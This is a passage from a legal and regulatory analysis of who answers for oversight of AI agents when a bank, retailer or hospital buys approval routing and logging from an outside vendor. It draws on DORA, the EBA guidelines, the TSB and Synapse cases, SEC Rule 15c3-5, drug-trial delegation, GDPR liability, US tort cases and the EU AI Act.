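A regulator licenses a bank after examining its finances, managers and controls. If the bank could hand over its duties along with the work, the regulator would end up relying on a company it had never examined. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes guidance for the EU's bank supervisors, says in its *Draft consultation paper on the guidelines on sound management of third-party risk* (2025) that a bank must not outsource so much that it becomes an "empty shell" without the substance to keep its licence.

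Regulators also have to protect depositors. Few depositors could name the company that runs their bank's computers. They have no contract with it and would find it hard to sue it over a failed payment. The bank chose the supplier, agreed the terms and can end the contract, so it is in a much better position to demand good work.

Supervisors in many countries share this approach. The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, replaced a 2005 paper on outsourcing with its *Principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025). The principles cover the whole life of a supplier relationship and stress the role of the board and senior managers, according to A&O Shearman's *BCBS principles for the sound management of third-party risk* (2025). The Committee cannot make law, so it relies on national supervisors to apply the principles.

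### What EU law requires of a bank

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the European Union's main law on technology suppliers, and has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms. Under Article 28, a firm that uses outside technology services remains "fully responsible" for its duties under DORA and other financial law. It must keep a register of its technology contracts and report on new ones to its supervisor at least once a year. Before signing a contract, it must investigate the supplier, look for conflicts of interest and consider how hard the supplier would be to replace.

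The rules are stricter for services that support a "critical or important function", such as making payments. For these, the bank needs a tested exit plan that identifies a replacement supplier or a way to bring the work back in-house.

DORA makes the bank's board ultimately responsible for technology risk, and board members must keep their knowledge up to date. All but the smallest firms must also make a senior manager responsible for overseeing supplier risk, or create a role to monitor the contracts.

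Article 6 of DORA comes closest to covering the purchase of oversight. A bank may hire another company to verify that it follows DORA's rules on managing technology risk, but the bank remains fully responsible for that verification, so it is accountable if the work is done badly.

For services other than technology, the EBA published final guidelines on 18 September 2026 to replace its 2019 outsourcing guidelines. According to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), the new guidelines apply to banks, payment and e-money institutions, and some investment firms. They cover supplier arrangements in general, including many that the old definition of outsourcing left out. The exceptions include technology services under DORA, statutory audits, market information and global payment networks. The guidelines had no start date when the law firm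 described them on 1 October. Firms are to have two years to bring existing contracts for critical or important functions into line.

### Can regulators reach the supplier?

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, American regulators can examine a company that performs certain services for a bank as if the bank were doing the work on its own premises. In June 2023, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued joint guidance on managing suppliers. It restates that hiring another company does not reduce a bank's responsibility to operate safely and obey the law, and it describes what a bank should consider at each stage of the relationship, from planning to termination. Unlike DORA, the guidance is not legally binding, so it does not require banks to adopt the contract terms it suggests.

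The EU directly supervises only the suppliers whose failure could harm many financial firms at once. Its three supervisory authorities, for banks, insurers and financial markets, identify them partly from the registers that firms keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They published the first list on 18 November 2025, with 19 companies on it (TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes the selection). Grouped by their main business, they are:

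- **Cloud and software:** Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP.
- **Technology services:** Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data and Tata Consultancy Services.
- **Data centres and telecoms:** Equinix, InterXion, Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange.
- **Financial data and systems:** Bloomberg, FIS and LSEG Data and Risk.

One of the three authorities acts as "lead overseer" for each company. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a company withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The maximum total is less than two days' turnover, or about 0.5% of a year's. The money goes to the EU's budget, so it does not compensate a bank or its customers.

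Those penalties don't apply to a supplier that simply rejects a recommendation. It has 60 days to agree or explain why not, and the overseer can publicise a poor explanation. The EU's strongest measure against a supplier, used as a last resort, is for national supervisors to order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. The banks must then find a replacement.

Britain has a newer regime, in which the Treasury designates "critical third parties". Three regulators share the job of overseeing them: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Bank of England. Oversight of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle began on 13 July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). On 17 November the Treasury added five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, for a total of nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates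 BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

As in the EU, the UK regime does not relieve customers of responsibility. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* says that regulated firms must still investigate their suppliers, manage the risks and plan for failures. The regulators are seeking views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of the new oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

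### TSB and the manager who paid a fine

In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer system. Sabis, a technology company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, had built the system and was to run it. The data arrived safely, but the system immediately began to fail, disrupting all of TSB's branches and its telephone, online and mobile banking. The failures affected a large share of TSB's 5.2 million customers. The bank took until December to return to normal, and paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

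In December 2022, the regulators fined TSB, not Sabis, a total of £48.65 million for failing to manage the risks of the move and of its outsourcing. The FCA imposed £29.75 million of this and the PRA £18.9 million.

The PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time of the move, £81,620 in April 2023. Under British rules, senior managers must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business they are responsible for. The PRA found that Abarca had not ensured that TSB properly reassessed Sabis's abilities as the project went on, or that it obtained enough assurance that Sabis was ready.

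Abarca was fined for how he supervised the supplier, Sabis, not for Sabis's technical mistakes. A manager in charge of agent oversight could be judged in the same way. If a vendor's update let payments through without approval, a regulator might ask when the bank had last tested what happens when an approval request goes unanswered, who had seen the result, and what the manager had done about it. A manager who had arranged regular tests and acted on them would have a much better answer than one who had relied on the vendor's assurances.

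TSB and Sabis belonged to the same corporate group, but TSB still could not rely on common ownership in place of evidence. By the same reasoning, a bank that buys both its AI agents and their oversight from one supplier needs evidence too, however much it trusts that supplier.

Personal fines have limits as a deterrent. Abarca's came five years after the failure and was less than 0.2% of the bank's. But it penalised the manager who could have asked for better evidence, whereas the bank's owner, Sabadell, ultimately bore the cost of the bank's fine.

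### Synapse and the missing ledger

Synapse, an American company, connected financial apps with banks. App users' money was held in pooled accounts at several banks, and Synapse kept the record of how much belonged to each user. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and the following month more than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million.

The court-appointed trustee found that Synapse's ledger did not match the banks' records, and estimated that between $65 million and $96 million was missing. Deposit insurance did not cover the shortfall, because it pays out only when a bank fails and none of these banks had. A bank could count the money in its accounts but could not establish who owned it without a reliable ledger.

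In June 2024, the Federal Reserve ordered Evolve, one of Synapse's partner banks, to improve its management of partnerships with financial apps, but said the order was independent of Synapse's bankruptcy. The order named the bank and fined no individuals, so the case is more useful as a warning about outsourcing records than as an example of holding managers accountable.

The FDIC responded in September 2024 by proposing that banks holding pooled accounts of this kind be required to keep records of each owner's balance and reconcile them every day. A bank could let another company maintain the records only if the bank had direct, continuous and unrestricted access to them, even if that company became insolvent.

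An agent oversight log creates a similar dependence. The bank's payment system shows that money left, but only the vendor's log may show who approved it. The bank could copy the log every day and compare it with its own payment records. If the payment system shows 212 payments above the approval limit and the log shows 209 approvals, the bank has three payments to investigate that day. The bank would also still have its copy if the vendor went bankrupt.

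### A bank that buys oversight for its agents

Suppose an EU bank uses AI agents to refund disputed card charges and release payments that a fraud filter has held. The bank buys approval routing, enforcement and logging from the same vendor the retailer uses.

The vendor is almost certainly a technology provider under DORA, which defines technology services broadly as digital and data services supplied through technology systems on an ongoing basis. A subscription to software that checks agents' actions easily fits that definition. It doesn't matter how big the vendor is or that it never holds the bank's money.

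Classification is harder if the vendor also supplies the people who approve payments, because their work might fall under the EBA's guidelines while the software falls under DORA. Linklaters, a law firm, noted that the draft guidelines gave administrative work and customer service as examples of services outside DORA. PayTechLaw's *From Outsourcing to Third Party Arrangements* objected that many modern services are hard to classify as either technology or non-technology, and that the bank is responsible for classifying them correctly. A cautious bank would write one contract that satisfies both sets of rules.

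Whether the vendor supports a critical or important function depends on what the agents do. Under DORA, a function is critical or important if a disruption would materially harm the bank's financial performance or the soundness or continuity of its services, or if defective work would materially harm its compliance with the law. Booking meeting rooms would almost certainly not qualify, but releasing payments probably would, at least if the agents handle a substantial share of them.

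If a payment can't leave until the vendor's software replies, the bank can't convincingly argue that the agents perform the function while the vendor only watches. During an outage, the service would either delay customers' payments or release payments that the fraud filter had stopped, and either could damage the function it is supposed to protect.

Article 30 requires a written contract with particular terms. This table lists the most relevant ones and how they could apply to the bank's agents.

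| DORA's required term | What the bank could ask of the vendor |
|---|---|
| Full description of the service, with measurable targets | A maximum reply time, and a rule that unanswered requests stay blocked |
| Notice of developments that could materially affect the service | A warning before an update changes how approvals work |
| Access, inspection and audit by the bank and its supervisor | Release records and original log entries |
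| Help with incidents, free or at a price fixed in advance | Staff to trace wrongful payments, including at weekends |
| Access to data and its return if the vendor fails or the contract ends | The complete log, in a format the bank can read |
| Tested contingency plans and an exit period | Continued service while the bank moves to another vendor |

HiddenLayer's standard terms allow suspension without notice in some cases and leave backups to the customer. Terms like these would need to change to guarantee an orderly exit and a recoverable log.

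DORA also requires the bank to record, test and approve changes to its technology systems in a controlled way. If the vendor updates its software every week, the bank could test each release on a copy of the system first or repeat the unanswered-request test right after the update. Someone at the bank would also need to read the notices, or the notice clause would be of little use.

Article 30 sets no minimum for what the vendor must pay after a failure, so the bank might recover no more than the retailer's $60,000 after a faulty update. But the bank would have a contractual right to inspect the vendor's records, which the retailer might have to go to court to see.

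### What direct supervision can and cannot fix

A small savings bank has the same contractual right to inspect a cloud provider's data centre as a large one, but it may have nobody qualified to carry out the inspection. DORA makes some allowance for this by letting banks use a pool of auditors, or agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers. Firms with fewer than ten employees and very low turnover can delegate their audit rights to an independent company that the supplier appoints. The bank still has to check that the assessment covered the service it uses, as it would with a card-security attestation.

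Agent oversight may also involve small suppliers. If 200 banks each sent auditors to a vendor with 40 employees, the vendor would have little time left to run its service. One thorough audit shared with all 200 banks would cost less and probably find more problems.

Direct supervision helps small banks most when they deal with the largest suppliers, because a lead overseer can demand information that a savings bank would struggle to get. National supervisors must tell the affected banks about the risks the overseer identifies. But PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the European authorities' team at only about 30 supervisors from 2026, fewer than two for each company on the list, although national authorities also contribute staff.

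The overseer's powers are also limited outside the EU, where it can inspect premises only if the supplier consents and the local authorities don't object. Many of the listed companies are American, and some of the designations cover EU subsidiaries. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over cloud providers.

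Banks cannot individually solve the problem of shared suppliers. Fifty banks could each sensibly choose the same vendor and together create a serious weakness in the banking system. The Basel principles recognise this risk, which a summary from the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee) describes as dependence on one or a few suppliers, possibly across the whole sector. A bank usually does not know which suppliers its competitors use.

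The European Central Bank repeated the warning in November 2026. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with outside suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*. The first annual report under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The two figures count different things, and neither shows that suppliers are less reliable than banks, because that comparison depends on how much of the technology suppliers run.

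Direct supervision can help most here. An authority that can see thousands of firms' registers can find a common supplier, inspect it once and press for a fix that benefits every customer. But direct supervision currently covers only some sellers of agent oversight. AWS and Microsoft are on the EU's list, but CrowdStrike is not. No company on the list is mainly an agent oversight vendor, and a young one with 200 customers would be unlikely to meet the criteria, which are based on effects across the financial system.

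Morgan Lewis (2025) observed that some suppliers missing from the list arguably meet the criteria, and that regulators might watch them more closely through the listed companies' subcontracting. That would help more with a vendor that works for Amazon than with one that rents Amazon's computers to run its own product. In the second case, regulators could make sure that the computers were reliable without discovering that the vendor's software approved requests nobody had answered.

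Full responsibility can also become a formality if a bank completes its register, files the vendor's certificate and never tests whether the service stops a bad payment. BPFI (2025), which represents Irish banks, warned that the EBA's draft guidelines could add compliance work "without commensurate resilience benefits". Banks have an interest in lighter rules, but the concern is fair, because a reviewer could miss the one contract that needs attention in a register with 3,000 entries.

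The TSB fines best answer that objection because the regulators examined how the bank and its manager had actually supervised Sabis. The OCC's penalty against Capital One was also based on the bank's own risk management. However, both decisions came only after customers had suffered, and until something goes wrong, regulators may find it hard to tell a careful bank from a lucky one.

Direct supervision might even make banks' own checks more of a formality, if banks treat a supplier's designation as a seal of approval. Regulators designate a supplier because its failure would be dangerous, so its customers have reason to check it more carefully. A supervisor could counter this by asking the responsible manager to run a test payment above the approval limit, leave the approval request unanswered and watch what happens. The test would take a few minutes, and the bank wouldn't need an auditor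 in the vendor's offices.

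## Can a legal duty of oversight pass to the vendor?

Whether the customer alone is responsible for oversight depends on the law. Bank regulators let a bank outsource work but still hold it responsible for that work, and consultants now give much the same advice to companies of every kind. That advice does not hold under every law. A drug company can transfer its duties in a clinical trial to a contractor, and European data protection law lets a harmed person claim the whole loss from either the customer or the supplier.

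A duty can pass to a vendor with or without releasing the customer from its own duty. The law quite often gives the vendor a duty that a regulator or court will enforce against it, but it rarely releases the customer.

### Brokers must control their own limits

The closest legal parallel to agent oversight is an American rule on automated share trading. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers trade on stock exchanges under the broker's identity, with orders that never passed through the broker's own systems. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American securities markets.)

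Under the rule, a broker's software must check electronic orders before they reach the market and reject any that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, appear to be duplicates, or appear to have the wrong price or size. The SEC's example of a wrong price and size is a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 but orders 2 shares at $2,000. The retailer's $500 refund threshold is the same kind of control.

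The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. When several firms asked, the SEC confirmed that they could still buy the software from someone else. An independent company may design the software, run it on its own premises, maintain it and install upgrades, as long as the broker investigates whether each change works. The company may also monitor the checks alongside the broker's staff, who must be able to watch them in real time. But only the broker may decide to change a limit, and the company may adjust one only when the broker specifically instructs it to.

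A broker can't take the vendor's word that the software works, even if the vendor is a stock exchange. It also can't use software from the customer whose trades the software checks, because the customer would be "policing itself". The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

The SEC made one exception because some brokers pointed out that the firm dealing directly with an investor often knows things that the firm with access to the exchange does not. A broker with exchange access can give that other firm control of certain legal checks, such as whether an investment suits the investor or whether an account shows signs of insider trading. The other firm must itself be a registered broker and have better access to the investor's information, and a written contract must list the checks. The broker with exchange access can't hand over control of limits on credit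 and order size. It also remains ultimately responsible for the checks it does hand over, and has to keep reviewing the other firm's work.

This exception is the closest the rule comes to letting a broker pass a duty to someone else, and an ordinary software vendor would not qualify for it. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that a broker can't give control to a sister company merely because the two share an owner.

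Keeping the duty with the customer doesn't make the customer good at it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a list of findings from the body that polices American brokers, describes firms that relied on vendors' tools without investigating them properly or understanding how they worked. Some let an exchange or trading system set their financial limits for them. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025) describes a similar failure in a case about money laundering. A firm that mainly traded penny stocks had bought its procedures from a vendor and never changed the generic list of warning signs that came with them. (Some of the penalties in that case are under review.)

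The argument for the rule is that somebody must always be answerable. The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC that an exchange must be able to hold a specific party responsible for each order, and that having to investigate first who was behind the broker would be impractical. This argument is convincing for a regulator that deals with millions of orders, but the rule is less help to the broker because, like the bank rules, it doesn't require the vendor to repay anything.

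### The European rule asks for knowledge

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) is slightly looser for firms that trade by algorithm. A firm that buys or outsources its trading software remains fully responsible for following the regulation, and must have the software's documentation and "sufficient knowledge" of the software. The article on bought software doesn't require exclusive control. For firms that lend their market access to clients, however, the regulation has a rule very like the American one, under which a third party may supply the controls but only the firm may set or change their limits.

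ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, explained in a non-binding briefing in February 2026 how it expects national supervisors to apply these rules. It accepts that a firm may lack direct control over a system it has bought. The firm can then meet some technical requirements through a contract in which the provider promises that the system complies. But the firm must still help choose the limits and be able to suspend trading without the provider's consent or help.

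A good test of any deployer's control is whether it can cut off its agent's access without the vendor's help. A retailer that could block its agent from the payment system on a Saturday night would have real control over the agent, whoever wrote the approval software. If it had to wait for the vendor's support desk to open, it would be formally responsible for the agent but have little control over it.

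### Duties that move in a drug trial

In the United States, the company that organises a trial of a new drug, called the sponsor, has many legal duties. It must choose qualified doctors to run the trial, monitor their work, and promptly tell them and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious new risks. Many sponsors hire a *contract research organisation* to do much of this.

Federal regulations (eCFR, section 312.52) let the sponsor transfer any or all of these duties, but only in writing. If the sponsor transfers only some duties, the document must describe each one, and any duty it leaves out stays with the sponsor. The research organisation must follow the rules for the duties it has accepted, and faces "the same regulatory action as a sponsor" if it fails.

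A sponsor applying to start testing a drug must also give the FDA the research organisation's name and address and a list of the duties transferred to it, as FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* sets out. An inspector who finds that nobody monitored a trial site can therefore look up who was responsible for monitoring it.

The rule for omitted duties is clever because it gives the sponsor, which usually knows the whole trial best, a strong reason to list every duty. The list resembles the card industry's responsibility matrix, except that listed duties transfer to the contractor.

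If a law copied this arrangement for agent oversight, the retailer and its vendor might list the vendor's duties as holding every refund above $500 until a named manager answers and keeping each log entry for seven years. The duty to notice that a manager was approving a refund every two minutes would stay with the retailer unless the two companies listed it too. The vendor's faulty update would breach a listed duty, so the regulator could act against the vendor directly.

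Even in drug trials, the transfer is only partial. The regulation transfers duties owed to the regulator but does not mention compensation for an injured patient. Elaine Tseng, a lawyer at King & Spalding, told a conference that sponsors can't transfer their potential liability by delegating work, according to FDAnews' *Sponsors’ Delegation Won’t Transfer Liability to CROs*. ICH E6, the international guideline on good practice in trials, also leaves the sponsor ultimately responsible for the quality of the trial's data. A sponsor that hired a bad research organisation might therefore escape a penalty for a missed inspection but still face a patient's lawsuit.

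The arrangement also needs a regulator with power over the contractor, which two companies can't create by agreement. Without a law that grants that power, a document transferring the duty from the retailer to its vendor is an ordinary contract, under which the vendor may have capped its liability at $60,000.

### Data protection law binds both

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the retailer sells to Europeans and its oversight vendor's log contains shoppers' names and addresses, the retailer is normally the controller and the vendor a processor.

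Article 28 requires the controller to choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees and to sign a contract with it. The processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, protect the data, and delete or return it when the service ends. It also has to keep its own record of what it does with the data. Regulators can enforce these duties against the processor directly.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Mobius Solutions €1 million on 11 December 2025. Mobius, an Israeli company, had provided marketing services to the music streaming platform Deezer. A breach put the data of about 46 million Deezer users on the dark web, including names, ages, e-mail addresses and listening habits, according to Botchorichvili's *France*.

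The CNIL penalised Mobius for three failures. Mobius kept copies of the data after its work for Deezer ended, although the contract required it to delete them. It also used the data to improve its own services, which no contract clause allowed without Deezer's instruction, according to the CNIL's *Data breach*. Finally, it kept no record of its processing. Mobius argued that employees had copied the data without management's knowledge, but EBN Law's *Israeli-based marketing company fined by CNIL with €1 million under GDPR* explains that the CNIL held the company responsible for its staff and internal controls.

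Oversight vendors have an obvious temptation to reuse customer data as Mobius did, because thousands of logged actions from real customers would be excellent material for improving a filter. A vendor that did so without permission could itself be fined. If it got permission, it would become the controller for that use and take on a controller's duties (PPC Land's *Deezer's marketing partner hit with €1 million in processor violations*).

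Controllers remain accountable even when regulators fine processors. Data Protection Report's *Cybersecurity and personal data* (2026) lists four significant French fines in two months, against both controllers and processors. The largest was €42 million, for a big internet provider.

A fine doesn't compensate the people whose data leaked, so they need to claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. But if the controller and processor are both responsible for the damage, each is liable to the victim for all of it. Whichever pays can then claim back the other's share.

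Suppose thieves steal the retailer's log from the vendor, and a court awards 10,000 shoppers €100 each, or €1 million in total. The retailer had sent the vendor far more data than necessary, and the vendor had left the log unprotected. If the court puts 30% of the responsibility on the retailer and 70% on the vendor, the shoppers can still collect the full €1 million from the retailer, which can then claim €700,000 from the vendor. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the retailer bears the whole loss.

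This is hard on the retailer, but the retailer, unlike the shoppers, chose the vendor. The shoppers also don't have to work out which company made which mistake before anyone pays them. The vendor's liability cap doesn't bind them either, because they never agreed to it. The vendor might still try to invoke the cap when the retailer claims its €700,000, so the contract should specify whether the cap covers such claims.

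A missing log is also a bigger problem for the vendor under Article 82 than under an ordinary contract, where the retailer generally has to prove that the vendor broke its promise. Under the GDPR, once victims have shown that a breach of the rules harmed them, a company involved in the processing escapes liability only by proving that it was "not in any way responsible". That would be hard for a vendor that had lost its own records to prove.

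All of this applies only to personal data. If the agent refunds $900 to a shopper who was owed nothing, the retailer has lost money but nobody's data has leaked, and Article 82 gives the retailer no claim against the vendor.

### When hiring a good contractor is no defence

Where no statute divides responsibility, courts apply general negligence principles. In the United States, a company that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness, though it remains liable for its own, such as hiring an obviously incompetent contractor. The main exception is a *non-delegable duty*. Despite the name, the company may delegate the work, but it stays liable if the contractor does it badly.

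In *Kleeman v. Rheingold* (1993), a law firm hired a process server to deliver the court papers that would start a client's malpractice suit against a doctor. The process server gave the papers to the doctor's secretary instead of the doctor, and the client lost the right to sue because the deadline had passed. New York's highest court held that the firm owed its client a non-delegable duty to deliver the papers carefully, so it could not blame the process server. The client had hired the firm to start a lawsuit and had no say in who would deliver the papers.

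The retailer's shoppers are in a similar position, because they deal with the retailer and most would not know that an oversight vendor existed. But the court in *Kleeman* acknowledged that there is no clear test for which duties are non-delegable, and that the answer depends on public policy. Courts have not yet settled whether overseeing an AI agent is a non-delegable duty. They would probably be more willing to say it is for an agent that adjusts patients' medicines than for one that hands out refunds.

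The deployer would often be liable even without the doctrine. It gave the agent access to the payment system, wrote the rules and chose the approvers, so a victim could claim that the deployer itself was negligent. The doctrine matters most when the deployer acted sensibly and only the vendor was careless.

### When an outsider can sue the vendor

A contractor normally owes its duties to the customer that hired it, and outsiders can't sue merely because it broke the contract. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, describes an exception in section 324A. It covers someone who agrees to provide a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect other people. If they do it carelessly and someone suffers physical harm, they may be liable in any of three situations:

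- their carelessness increased the risk;
- they had taken over a duty that their customer owed to the injured person;
- the harm happened because the customer or the injured person relied on them.

New York's courts are stricter. In *Espinal v. Melville Snow Contractors* (2002), a woman slipped on ice in a car park and sued the company the property's owner had hired to clear snow. The state's highest court held that the company owed her no duty. A contractor owes a duty to outsiders if it "launches a force or instrument of harm", if the injured person relied on it to keep doing its job, or if it has entirely replaced the owner's duty to keep the place safe. None of these applied. The company had to plough only after more than three inches of snow had fallen, and the owner still had the duty to inspect the property.

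The court contrasted this with *Palka v. Servicemaster* (1994), in which a fan fell off a hospital wall and injured a nurse. The hospital had hired an outside company to manage its maintenance and given up its own programme. Because that company had taken over the whole job, the nurse could sue it.

Suppose a hospital's agent reorders and schedules medicines, and an oversight vendor sends any unusual dose to a pharmacist. An update makes silence count as approval, and a patient gets a dangerous dose. Under section 324A, the patient would have a decent argument that the update increased the risk, and another that the hospital stopped its own checks because it relied on the vendor. In New York the second argument would probably fail, because the patient had never heard of the vendor and so couldn't have relied on it. If the hospital still set the dose limits and named the pharmacists, the vendor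 hadn't entirely replaced it either. The patient would have to persuade the court that the update itself launched the harm.

The more control a deployer keeps, as the SEC would want, the easier it is for the vendor to argue that it never took over the deployer's duty. Contract terms that leave every setting to the customer also support that argument, even against people who never signed them. A vendor that writes the rules, supplies the reviewers and runs the whole service would be much more exposed to liability.

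Section 324A also covers only physical harm, so a shopper who lost money or time because the agent wrongly cancelled an order could not use it.

### What each pattern depends on

| Pattern | Who answers for the oversight | Does the customer stay responsible? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer keeps control (Rule 15c3-5) | Customer | Yes, fully | A customer that understands the software; a registered broker if any check is to move |
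| Duties move in writing (drug trials) | Contractor, for the listed duties | For unlisted duties, and perhaps for injuries | A complete list and a regulator with power over the contractor |
| Law binds both (GDPR) | Each for its own duties | Yes, if it shares responsibility for the damage | Personal data; a vendor able to pay its share |
| Courts decide case by case | Customer, contractor or both | Usually, if the duty is non-delegable | The kind of harm, how much the contractor took over, and whether it can pay |

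Most agent oversight vendors would currently meet few of these conditions. They need no special licence to sell the service, so a regulator has no register to consult and no licence to revoke. A written list of duties is much easier to arrange than licensing, and the retailer could ask for one when it next renews its contract. The list would help in a contract dispute, but it wouldn't involve a regulator.

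If the law moved a duty of oversight entirely to a small vendor, the victims of a large failure might win in court and collect almost nothing, because the vendor could not pay and the deployer that chose it would owe them nothing. Deployers would then have a reason to hire the cheapest vendor willing to take on the duty. Joint liability avoids this, because a deployer that may have to pay the vendor's share will want to check the vendor's accounts and insurance before hiring it.

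## What do AI laws say when a third party supplies the oversight?

Oversight vendors need no special licence, but general AI laws still affect them and their customers. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed. For AI systems it treats as high-risk, it requires human oversight, automatic record-keeping and cooperation between suppliers. It places most of these duties on the companies that supply or use the AI system, and an oversight vendor may do neither.

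### Providers, deployers and everyone else

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a *provider* as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. A retailer that builds an agent for its own use is therefore both. If it buys a finished agent from a software firm, the firm is normally the provider and the retailer is only the deployer.

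It is less clear who counts as the provider when the retailer pays a contractor to build the agent. According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), it takes careful analysis to decide how much control over the work makes the customer the provider.

The Act calls the parties it regulates *operators*: providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. Companies that supply tools or services are not on that list, although one article gives them a duty.

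An oversight vendor may still be the provider of its own product under the Act, which defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A guardrail that uses a language model to judge tool calls fits that definition. A rule that holds every refund above $500 probably doesn't, because the software only applies a rule that a person wrote. But most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems, and AI agents don't automatically count as high-risk (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

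### Which agents are high-risk, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of what people use it for. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Refunds are not on the list, so the Act's high-risk rules would not have applied in the retailer's case.

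Suppose the retailer runs a second agent, bought from a software firm, that sorts job applications and proposes rejections. The same vendor holds each rejection until a recruiter approves it. Because this agent helps decide who gets a job, it would normally be high-risk.

The main duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

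A recruiting agent launched before December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only once its design changes significantly. Agent software changes so often that this exemption may not last, but a provider and a deployer could easily disagree about which update ended it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

### Can a company buy human oversight?

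The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer may organise its own resources for this, which seems to allow buying a service that routes approvals, and the article doesn't require the overseers to be its employees. A vendor could perhaps supply the reviewers, if the deployer gave them real power to overrule the agent. But the deployer would still have to make sure they were suitable.

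Software alone would not meet that duty. IAPP warns deployers that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. They need a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a way to escalate problems, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A good approval service could produce much of this evidence, but it couldn't make a recruiter competent or ensure that her manager lets her refuse an approval.

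A separate vendor's review process can also conflict with the agent's instructions. Suppose the instructions require recruiters to read the whole application before rejecting anyone, but the vendor's message shows a four-line summary and a button. If a recruiter relied on the summary, the retailer would breach its duty to use the agent as instructed. Only the retailer was in a position to compare the summary with the instructions, since the agent's provider might never have seen the summary and the vendor might never have seen the instructions.

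Deployers must also monitor high-risk systems. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately. Article 26 gives an oversight vendor no role in this monitoring or reporting. If the vendor notices a recruiter approving 600 rejections an hour, its contract will probably determine whether it must report it.

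### Who keeps the logs?

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (European Commission edition) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes. Providers must keep these logs for at least six months under Article 19 (reproduced by activeMind.legal), and deployers must do the same under Article 26. Both must keep the logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

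Article 3 doesn't define "control". If it means physical possession, a vendor that holds the only copy of the log has control and the retailer does not. The vendor is neither provider nor deployer of the recruiting agent, so nobody would have to keep the log. If control includes the right to obtain the log, the retailer must make sure the log is kept. This wider reading makes more sense, because otherwise a deployer could avoid the duty by paying someone else to store its records.

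The contract could still affect whether the customer controls the log. Terms like HiddenLayer's, which make such data the customer's content, suggest that it does. A retailer with no right to export its log could argue more convincingly that it lacked control, but it would be getting a much worse service. It would be safer keeping its own copy for six months than relying on that argument.

There is another difficulty, because these duties cover logs that the high-risk system itself generates. The agent's log may show that it proposed rejecting an applicant, while only the vendor's separate software records which recruiter approved. Article 12 expressly requires a record of who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. For a recruiting agent, the best evidence that a person was involved may therefore fall outside the duty to keep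 logs. (Data protection law may separately govern how long the vendor can keep applicants' details.)

### An agreement that can leave out the deployer

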